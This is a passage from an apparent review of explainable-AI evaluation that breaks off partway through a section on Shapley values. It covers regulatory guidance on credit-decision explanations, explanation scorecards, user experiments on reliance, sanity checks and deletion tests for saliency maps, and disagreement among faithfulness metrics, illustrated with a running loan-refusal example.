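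In a separate change, the CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One eliminates the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender had not intended to discriminate. An applicant who learned that the lender had counted their postcode would therefore have one fewer argument against its use. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* reports that US banking agencies have also adopted more flexible guidance on how banks manage the risks of their models.

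In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Even if a lender truthfully states in a letter that it used length of employment, that would not settle whether it should have used it.

### Explanation types in UK guidance

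The UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, took a broader approach in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020). Their guidance describes six types of explanation, which an organisation chooses from and prioritises according to the situation:

| Type | What it covers | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for a decision, in accessible language | The points lost for the missed payment and the postcode |
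| Responsibility | Who developed and runs the system, and who can review a decision | The team to contact for a human review |
| Data | Which data the system used, and how | The payment record and where it came from |
| Fairness | Steps to avoid bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment | How the lender tested the postcode flag for bias |
| Safety and performance | Steps to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | How often the score correctly predicts repayment |
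| Impact | The effects of the system on individuals and society | What a refusal means for the applicant's other options |

These types are not levels, since a lender could provide five of them in great detail and still leave out the rationale, which most directly explains why it refused the loan. However, an applicant who wants to challenge the refusal may find the name of a reviewer or the results of a bias test more useful than a more precise score.

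The guidance also distinguishes explanations of a particular outcome from explanations of how an organisation designed and managed its system. Evidence about the process can show that a lender took care, but not that the reasons in a particular letter are true. The guidance is not a statutory code, and it predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which changed the UK's rules on automated decisions. UK courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account, but since Brexit they do not have to follow it.

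## Scorecards for explanation depth and experiments with users

Researchers have built tools to grade how deep an explanation goes, which neither the EU's rights to an explanation nor the UK's six explanation types do. These tools include a seven-level scorecard, a detailed scoresheet and a formula that computes a score from text. Other researchers give people explanations and measure what they can then do. In one set of experiments, people who could see exactly how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes.

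### The Explanation Scorecard

Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, grade an explanation by how well it supports "sensemaking", the user's own effort to work out how a system behaves. Their Explanation Scorecard grew out of a research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Early in that programme, developers simply assumed that the system gives an explanation, the user understands it and performance improves. Hoffman and colleagues call this "spoon feeding" and argue that people have to build a mental model for themselves, by comparing cases, guessing at a rule and testing the guess. Their evidence includes decades of research on tutoring software, and memory experiments from the 1970s in which people who processed the meaning of material remembered it better than people who attended to its surface.

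The Scorecard has seven levels:

| Level | What the user gets | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the system looked at | A list: income, missed payments, postcode |
| 2. Successes | Cases the system got right | Approved applicants who repaid |
| 3. Failures | Cases the system got wrong | Approved applicants who defaulted |
| 4. AI reasoning | How the system decides | The scoring formula |
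| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got those cases wrong | "The formula ignores existing debts" |
| 6. Exploration | What would change the result | An online form that recalculates the score |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the system or its explanations | The same form, which improves with users' feedback |

Failures rank above successes because a failure can disprove a user's guess about the rule. A system receives the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches, even if it skips some lower levels. These levels apply to any audience, whereas the three "levels" in *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) are layers of explanation for different audiences, so the third is the most accessible to the public but not necessarily the deepest.

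Hoffman and colleagues found 165 reports on explainable AI and scored the 34 systems for which a report included real machine-generated explanations. Nine systems were at Level 1, three at Level 2, two at Level 3, six at Level 4, none at Level 5, twelve at Level 6 and two at Level 7. Their conclusion puts 11 reports at the top two levels, but the individual scores add up to 14. At first, two raters agreed on only about half of the systems. The team reached full agreement after three rounds of scoring, but it also revised the definitions along the way, so it is unclear how well new raters would agree.

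Some scores show that an explanation's level depends little on how accurately it describes the system. One system at Level 4, "AI reasoning", wrote reasons for a program's moves in the video game Frogger, but Hoffman and colleagues note that these reasons did not describe how the program works. A study of apartment prices received Level 1, although some participants saw the model's complete formula.

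The invented letter that gave the applicant's short employment as the reason for rejection would score even higher. It said the applicant would be approved after a full year in the job, which is a counterfactual, and the raters gave Level 6 to a loan system that offered counterfactuals of this kind. The letter would therefore rank above the lender's true formula, which would be at Level 4.

Hoffman and colleagues do not present the Scorecard as a measure of explainability in the technical sense. They also leave open whether explanations at higher levels give users richer mental models, and recommend experiments to find out.

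### A scoresheet that covers reliability

Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) consider a single number from 1 to 7 too coarse. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* presents a longer form that an assessor can use to evaluate a system, or a buyer can use to specify one. The form records whether outsiders have access to the code, the training data and the developers, and whether users can learn how the system works and how well it performs. For explanations of single outputs, it records their features, the concepts they use, the types of question they answer and whether the system generates them automatically.

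The form also has an entry for "veracity", where the assessor rates the reliability of the explanations as low or high and records the steps that ensure it. Winikoff and colleagues took the idea of a scoresheet from IEEE 7001 but point out that the standard's own example, a medical diagnosis system, does not cover whether an explanation matches the actual reason.

An explanation can get a high rating if the system generates it directly from the part that made the decision, or from a log of what that part did. If a separate model generates the explanation, the developer needs to test whether that model agrees with the part that made the decision. An assessor can ask the developers how the system produces its explanations, or run an experiment to look for two cases in which the system behaves differently but the explanation mentions only features that the cases share.

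This test would show that both of the lender's letters are misleading. Two applicants might both be in income band 3, each with one missed payment and seven months in the job. One lives in a flagged district and scores 3, while the other scores 5 and gets the loan. Neither the missed payment nor the short employment can explain the difference. But the analyst's short-employment formula would still pass the test if the assessor drew every pair from the lender's files.

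Winikoff and colleagues tried the scoresheet on six systems. One was ChatGPT, which they asked to plan visits to Wellington, New Zealand, and then to explain its plans. Their transcripts give the following evidence for individual items:

| Item | Evidence from ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Reliability | No information on any steps to make explanations match the actual reasons |
| Automation | ChatGPT wrote every explanation itself |
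| Interactivity | Users could ask follow-up questions |
| Confidence | No explanation came with a confidence level |
| Scope | The reasons for visiting a wine region did not include a warning that the trip is hard without a car |
| "Why?" | The wine region is close, scenic and good for food and wine |
| "Why not?" | Asked why it had left out a gelato shop, ChatGPT praised the shop and offered to add it |
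| "Why this rather than that?" | The cable car is iconic and easy to reach; a tour of parliament may need more time and booking |
| "How could I get this outcome?" | A revised plan with a Māori cultural evening |
| "What if?" | The cable car still fits into half a day |

Winikoff and colleagues expected ChatGPT to do badly at providing explanations but found that it did quite well. They still concluded that users could not rely on its explanations.

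The transcripts support that caution. The answer about the gelato shop gives no reason for leaving it out. ChatGPT also cited limited time as a reason for leaving out the parliament tour, but its next plan offered the tour as an optional stop, even though that plan also had to fit in the cultural evening. One such inconsistency is weak evidence because a chatbot's plans can vary by chance, but an assessor could collect such evidence systematically.

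A planning program for a service robot had the opposite profile to ChatGPT. Its explanations were reliable because it logged what it did and why, but developers had to assemble them by hand. An overall grade could easily favour ChatGPT, whereas the scoresheet rates the two strengths separately. However, only its three designers had used the scoresheet when they published it, and a developer's assurance could be enough for a "high" rating.

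### Degree of Explainability

In *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) present the Degree of Explainability (DoX), a score designed to work without human raters. It builds on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that explaining something means answering questions about it in order to produce understanding. A text scores higher when it can answer more of the basic questions about a subject.

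A program first splits the text into small details, roughly one per clause. It then combines each aspect of the subject, such as "angina", with each question word, such as "why", to make questions like "Why angina?". A language model converts questions and details into lists of numbers, and the similarity between two lists serves as an estimate of how well the detail answers the question. The program discards near-duplicates and weak matches, adds up the rest, and takes an average:

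average DoX = (sum of P(q, a) over all q and a) ÷ (number of question words × number of aspects)

Here P(q, a) is the total relevance of all details to the question formed from question word q and aspect a. For six aspects of heart disease, a one-line statement that angina occurs when part of the heart is short of oxygen scores 0.29 on average, with 0.57 for "why" and 0 for "who". A sentence about a journal accepting a paper scores 0 for every question.

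Because P is a sum, longer texts tend to score higher. Sovrano and Vitali tested a credit approval system that used a neural network and displayed the factors an applicant would have to change. It scored 1.19. When they added 58 web pages, mostly from a consumer site about credit scores, the score rose to 18.75. Those pages can explain general terms such as "hard inquiry", but they cannot show why the network refused a particular applicant.

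A user study of 103 people supported the score in a limited sense. Of these, 51 used the original system and 52 used a version that let them browse the extra material. The second group did significantly better on the five of seven quiz questions that could not be answered from the original screen, which is unsurprising because only that group had the answers. A study in which 89 students used a heart disease predictor gave similar results.

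Sovrano and Vitali state that DoX assumes the text is correct and that evaluators should combine it with other measures. On DoX alone, the letter about employment could score as well as a true letter of similar length and wording.

### Three kinds of evaluation

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers often judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of evaluation, which researchers still use to classify experiments:

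| Kind | Who takes part | Task | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts or real users | The real task, or part of it | Loan officers use explanations to find wrongful refusals |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers read the formula and predict a decision |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A calculation that stands in for quality | A program counts the factors in the formula |

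Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence that an explanation helps, because it directly tests the system on the task it was built for, but it is expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing a system's explanations with ones that people write, since improving on no explanation may be easy.

Human-grounded experiments are cheaper and can use larger samples. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, which measures plausibility. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from an explanation and an input. In counterfactual simulation, they say what change to the input would produce a different output. Both simulation tasks measure simulatability. The 2026 test by Mayne, Kang and colleagues is a forward simulation in which language models replace the human participants, so it can cover thousands of questions but does not show what people would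 understand.

DoX is a functionally grounded measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most appropriate for types of model that experiments with people have already validated. Researchers have often skipped such experiments. Only 11 of the 165 reports that Hoffman and colleagues found discussed experiments in which people worked with the system.

### The apartment experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on simulatability. The four online experiments involved 3,800 people and used apartment prices in New York. The model was a linear formula, much like the lender's. In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight factors, and saw either its complete formula or only its predictions. The fifth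 group had no model.

All participants who were shown a model saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between these groups came from how the model looked on the screen. For each of twelve apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price estimate.

As expected, people who saw the two-factor formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they did not follow those predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-factor model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions.

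The last two apartments were included because the formula overpriced them. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the second and third bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who could not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw a formula made larger errors on it than those with a black box, and people with no model did best.

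A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave nearly the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than people who saw the formula in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note that pointed out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload caused people who were busy with the formula to overlook the odd number of bathrooms. In line with this, the group that saw all eight factors and their weights was the worst at guessing the model's predictions on ordinary apartments.

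These explanations were completely faithful because participants saw the model itself. This lets the experiments separate faithfulness from usefulness more cleanly than most studies can. The explanations helped people predict the model's output, but made them worse at catching its errors unless something drew their attention to the unusual cases. The participants were lay people, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms either way.

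### Acceptance and confidence

Explanations should help people accept a model's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice, which researchers call appropriate or calibrated reliance. In many early studies, researchers could not distinguish this from persuasion. If a model is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, any explanation that persuades the person to accept all of the model's advice, even a nonsensical one, raises their accuracy to 90%.

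Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. If both are right 80% of the time, a person who accepts every recommendation stays at 80%, and the team can outperform both members only if the person accepts some recommendations and rejects others. They ran studies on three datasets, with and without explanations. Teams outperformed both the person and the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

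That study predates chatbots that explain almost any answer in fluent prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024; journal version 2025), participants read language models' answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short-answer questions, then judged how likely each answer was to be correct.

The researchers measured these judgements by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and only 60% are correct, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points. The error was much larger for people's confidence than for the models' internal confidence. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about likely mistakes that their standard explanations left out. On multiple-choice questions, the main problem was that people overestimated the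 models. Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

If an assessor grades depth by giving credit for detail, a developer can earn that credit with longer explanations, and users may then trust wrong answers more.

### Whether users' performance is the right test

Experiments with users can show that people understand an explanation well enough to predict the model's behavior, that the explanation helps them with a task, or that they rely on the model more when it is right. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, such experiments cannot establish faithfulness, because people can succeed with a false explanation or fail with a true one.

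For example, anyone who can do the arithmetic could use the analyst's false formula to predict every decision in the lender's files. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, a true formula made people worse at one of their tasks. A researcher who treated performance as a measure of faithfulness would have rated that formula as less faithful.

One reply is that explanations exist to serve users, so they should be tested by how well users perform with them, and faithfulness matters only as far as it improves that performance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that users' behaviour should define interpretability.

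The reply is convincing when the goal is a good result that researchers can check independently. If doctors find more tumours with highlighted scans, and biopsies confirm the findings, patients benefit even if the highlights do not show what the network used. The trial still has to cover the conditions in which doctors will use the system, because highlights that happen to help at one hospital may not help at another.

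It can even work for the lender, if researchers measure what happens to applicants after the refusal. Applicants surveyed on the day they are refused might prefer the letter about employment, because it is clear and gives them something to do. But in a trial that followed applicants for a year, researchers would find people who had waited, applied again and been refused again.

The reply fails when users need the system's actual reasons, for example to contest a decision or check it for discrimination. The loan letter mentioned the missed payment but left out the postcode. An applicant who follows its advice and later applies with no missed payments on record will score 7 and get the loan. If a trial measured success by approvals, this letter would count as a success, although the applicant still would not know that their postcode had lowered their score by 2 points.

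## Randomisation and deletion tests of saliency maps

Experiments with users cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, so researchers also test explanations on the model itself. They alter the model or its input and check whether the explanation and the output change as they should. They developed many of these tests for saliency maps.

### How a gradient saliency map works

An image classifier computes a score for every class it knows, such as "dog" or "ship". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built a saliency map from the gradient, which measures how fast the score would change if someone changed a pixel slightly. The brightness of the map at row i and column j is

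M(i, j) = the largest of |∂S/∂I(i, j, c)| over the colour channels c

Here S is the score of the class, I is the image, and c stands for red, green or blue. The vertical bars drop the sign, so a pixel is bright if a small change in one of its colours would raise or lower the score a lot. The map takes very little computation because one backward pass through the network gives all these values.

In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

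The lender's formula is linear, so its gradient is its weights: 3 for income, −4 for missed payments and −2 for the postcode flag. These weights describe the model accurately, but they are the same for every applicant, including one who has never missed a payment. A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a change in each factor, not how much each factor contributed to a particular applicant's score. Some later methods therefore multiply the gradient by the input, which gives 9, −4 and −2 for the refused applicant.

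Simonyan and colleagues expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and they used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although they had not trained their network to locate objects. This suggests that the maps often fall on the object. But if maps were scored on how well they locate the object, a correct map for the medical classifier that relied on background text would score badly.

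### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some popular saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces the outlines in a picture without any model or training data. They devised two tests to find out which maps depend on the model at all.

The first test replaces the weights of a trained network with random numbers and recomputes the saliency map for the same image. One version starts at the layer nearest the output and works down until the whole network is random. Another randomises each layer separately and leaves the others with their trained weights. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network can only guess on new images, because the shuffled labels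 have no relationship to the images.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The formula above | Changed substantially |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight whole regions | Changed substantially |
| Guided BackProp | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Barely changed with random weights; with shuffled labels, still highlighted most of a digit |
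| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the maps of the previous two methods | Barely changed with random weights |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one | Outline of the object still visible, but positive and negative values scrambled |

A network stores what it learns in training in its weights. If randomising the weights leaves a saliency map unchanged, the map does not depend on what the network learned and so cannot describe it. The same reasoning applies to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example that if assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random does not change an explanation, the explanation did not show how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

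Suppose the lender's letters come from a program that ignores the formula and gives short employment as the reason for every refusal. If the lender replaced the weights 3, −4 and −2 with random numbers, an applicant refused both times would get the same letter, so the program would fail the randomisation test. However, a program that picked a reason at random each time would usually produce a different letter, and so would pass.

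### Criticism of the randomisation test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that this problem affects real maps. Evaluators often compare the maps from before and after randomisation using structural similarity, and a lower score makes the method look better. The paper proved that pure noise scores close to the lowest possible value, so gradient maps, which are noisy, gain an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

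Their other objection is that a partly randomised network still does some of what it did before. Many networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. They also found that Guided BackProp, which did badly on the randomisation test, clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the output fell. They conclude that randomisation can work as a pass-or-fail test but cannot rank the methods that pass.

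The choice of images also affects the test's result. Standard test images usually contain one object in the centre, and even an untrained network may respond to it, so the correct map can resemble a random network's map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, joined pairs of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. In their examples, Guided BackProp, which was known for failing the test, passed it by highlighting only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Their evidence is mainly sample maps, but it is enough to show that a failure can come from the task. Like Binder and colleagues, they accept that an explanation should depend on the model.

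*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two revised versions of the randomisation test. The first uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The second replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the explanation becomes after the whole network is randomised.

A saliency map can still pass or fail a randomisation test depending on which similarity measure the evaluator reports. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, which looks like a clear failure, but the overlap between the top 10% of patches before and after was only 0.109, about the level expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a network and got a rank correlation of about 1.00 for a method called SplitLRP, while structural similarity fell to between 0.45 and 0.56.

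### Deletion and insertion

A map that depends on the weights may still highlight the wrong pixels. Deletion tests check the ranking itself:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Replace the top few per cent with something neutral, such as grey or a blur, and record the model's score for its original answer.
3. Repeat until no original pixels are left, and plot the score against the share removed.
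4. Measure the area under the curve. If the ranking is good, the score collapses early and the area is small.

An insertion test starts from the neutral image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

Suppose an image has four regions, and the classifier depends mostly on region A, then B, then C, and not at all on D. One map ranks them in that order and another ranks them backwards:

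| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Insertion, A first | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Deletion, D first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, D first | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The first map scores 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and the second −0.40. The 2026 paper optimises its maps directly for this score. They should therefore score well, so the score is no longer independent evidence. The paper sensibly reports other measures too, such as the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

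### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, *ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations of language classifiers, introduced two simpler scores:

comprehensiveness = score for the full text − score without the highlighted words

sufficiency = score for the full text − score with only the highlighted words

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. Removing the words highlighted by the saliency map lowers the probability to 0.30, so comprehensiveness, which measures this drop, is 0.60. Keeping only those words gives 0.80, so sufficiency, the drop in this case, is 0.10. High comprehensiveness is good because it shows that the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, since a small drop means those words alone nearly reproduce the original result.

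The two scores can differ when the input contains redundant words. If the review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word alone is enough for the classifier to make its prediction, an explanation that highlights only "dreadful" will score very well on sufficiency and close to zero on comprehensiveness.

Researchers call these scores measures of faithfulness, but they depend only on the model's outputs, which makes them closer to measures of fidelity. For example, the second lender's program first refuses anyone with a flagged postcode, then anyone with three missed payments. An applicant with both is still refused if the missed payments are removed, or if only the missed payments are kept, and the same is true of the postcode. An explanation citing the missed payments and one citing the postcode therefore both score 0 for comprehensiveness and a perfect 0 for sufficiency, although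 the program stopped at the postcode.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A more general flaw in deletion tests is that greying out part of a photograph makes it unlike the training data. The model's output may then change because the picture is unusual, whether or not the deleted part mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy can fall because altered images differ from the training images. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. New networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53% accuracy. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information a network needs, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy occurred because it had not been trained on such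 images.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods on deletion and insertion tests also depends heavily on what the evaluator puts in place of the missing pixels. In the refused loan example, the replacement similarly affects the ranking of the factors. If an evaluator removes each factor by setting it to zero, the score changes by 9 for income, 4 for missed payments and 2 for the postcode. If the evaluator instead replaces each factor's points with the average for all applicants in the earlier example, the changes are 1.5, 1 and 1.5. The postcode moves from last place to joint first, and neither replacement is obviously wrong.

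### Retraining and fine-tuning

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The evaluator computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the pixels it ranks as most important with an average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The altered test images now resemble the network's training data, so if its accuracy is still much lower than the original network's, the replaced pixels probably carried useful information.

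*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* tested whether deletion tests need retraining, using artificial data in which only four of 16 features were informative. Features were removed according to a deliberately wrong ranking that put the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone. On real images, the plain gradient, Guided BackProp and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, did far better.

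ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues needed 540 altered datasets and trained five networks for each combination of method and amount removed. ROAR also evaluates a different model from the one the maps explain. Suppose the lender's neural network relies on the postcode, and that short employment and a flagged postcode always occur together in the lender's files. A network retrained without the postcode can use short employment instead and perform just as well. ROAR would then make the postcode look unimportant, although the original network relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is removed, so they test several levels of removal.

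Retraining can also leak information. If a map traces a bird exactly and the evaluator blanks out those pixels, the hole is shaped like a bird, and the new network can learn to recognise the hole. An accurate map would then appear to have marked nothing important. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another distortion, a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining the model for each explanation method. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, so the copy can handle missing parts without having been trained on any information from the maps. To score a map, the method removes a random portion of the highlighted pixels, up to the largest share of the image removed during fine-tuning. If that limit is 10% of a 1,000-pixel image and the map highlights 400 pixels, the method removes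 at most 100 of them.

To compare this test with others, they took maps from established methods and mixed in increasing amounts of noise. A good test should rank the cleanest map first and the noisiest last. In the results for one image dataset, with the signs arranged so that 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse, the tests that remove highlighted pixels did as follows:

| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared maps | GradCAM maps |
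|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| Partial random removal without fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For GradCAM, ROAR put the maps in almost the reverse of the correct order. F-Fidelity came closest to the correct order but did not match it exactly. When Zheng and colleagues removed the pixels that a map ranked lowest, all four tests found the correct order for both kinds of map.

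The experiment depends on the original map being faithful. If it was not, adding noise might not make it any less faithful, so the "correct" order could be wrong. Fine-tuning also means that the score applies to the fine-tuned copy, which may have learned to rely on more of the image than the original model does.

### Planted features

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance what the model will rely on. They plant a feature in the training data that predicts the label, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explanation points to it.

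*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a small patch to some of the dog pictures in a dataset of dogs, ships and cars. As the share of dogs with the patch rose, the network became worse at recognising ships with the patch and dogs without it, which confirmed that it was using the patch as a shortcut. For ships with the patch, a growing share of the pixels ranked in the top 10% for importance fell inside the patch, as expected if the ranking reflects what the network uses.

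The confirmation step distinguishes this test from comparing a map with a human's answer. Zheng and colleagues point out that human-marked "ground truth" reflects how people understand an example, which may not be how the model decides. A planted feature would have the same problem if the model ignored it.

Other researchers have planted features in models that combine images and text. In *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), the explanation attributed 74.9% of the result to the image when pictures of digits contained a planted marker, up from 39.6%. With a planted line of text, it attributed 72.9% to the text, up from 41.2%. The method flagged every case in which the model followed an image shortcut and 73.8% of those in which it followed a text shortcut, with no false alarms. Each group had only 10 or 15 inputs before filtering.

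An explanation method should also reflect how much a model relies on a shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which explains images through recognisable concepts, varied how often the shortcut appeared in training. As its classifiers relied less on the real concepts, both their accuracy without the shortcut and the importance the method gave those concepts fell. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. None of three variants of a competing method tracked the change reliably on both datasets.

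Planted-feature tests are the most direct of the group because the right answer is at least partly known. Passing one shows that a method can find a particular kind of feature in a particular model, but does not guarantee that its map is right about the rest of the image. A planted patch is also compact and easy to highlight, whereas a network that recognises dogs from texture or a combination of several cues is harder to explain with a map. Researchers use a similar approach for language models, planting hints in prompts.

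### Whether the metrics agree

Different metrics can prefer opposite explanations of the same output. Suppose another explanation of the film review highlights different words. Without them the classifier gives 0.50, and with only them it gives 0.88. Its comprehensiveness is 0.40, which is worse than the first explanation's 0.60, but its sufficiency is 0.02, which is better than 0.10. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that such reversals are possible between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity:

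infidelity = average of (predicted change in score − actual change in score)²

The evaluator randomly alters the input many times, uses the explanation's numbers to predict how much each alteration changes the model's score, and averages the squared prediction errors. A lower average is better.

Studies differ on how often metrics disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to these methods, cites work by Tomsett and others in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one metric often came last on another. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) found more agreement when they applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to four document-reading models across eight datasets. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly, but the researchers judged two metrics, infidelity and monotonicity,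 unreliable.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation into a small predictor and tests how well it matches the black box on new data. With all results pooled, the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.628 with those of faithfulness correlation, an established metric, where 1 is perfect agreement. Within a single dataset and model, where someone has to choose a method, the correlation was only 0.452. The correlation with infidelity there was nearly as high, at 0.433, although Saifullah and colleagues had found infidelity unreliable. The two studies used different data, and infidelity also depends on how the evaluator alters the inputs, so a reader cannot tell from a metric's name alone what the evaluator measured.

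Metrics can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records how the output changes, did best overall in *DocXEval*. Deletion metrics do much the same thing, so they may favour occlusion partly because they share its assumptions, including any mistaken ones about how the model processes a covered input.

*Navigating Disagreement* suggests choosing a metric by what the explanation is meant to show and what people will use it for. Sufficiency is the relevant score if a lender claims that certain words in an application were enough for a refusal, while comprehensiveness is relevant if the lender claims that the refusal depended on those words. Neither score would be adequate for a claim about how the model got from the words to the refusal.

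## Shapley values and disagreement between attribution methods

SHAP and LIME are two widely used attribution methods for data in tables, such as loan applications and medical records. Both give each factor a number for its contribution to a decision, and they often give different numbers for the same decision. Some of this disagreement is error, but some arises because the methods measure different things.

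### Shapley values

SHAP uses mathematics from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who work together can share what they earn. Suppose Ann alone can earn 10, Bob alone can earn 20, and together they can earn 50. If Ann starts and Bob joins, she adds 10 and he adds 40. If Bob starts, he adds 20 and she adds 30. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages what each person adds across all possible orders, so Ann gets 20 and Bob gets 30.

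For n players, the value for player i is

φᵢ = the sum, over every group S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is what group S can earn, and |S| is the number of people in it. The last bracket is what i adds by joining S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP. The players are the model's inputs, and v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their real values and other values fill in the rest. The resulting Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output.

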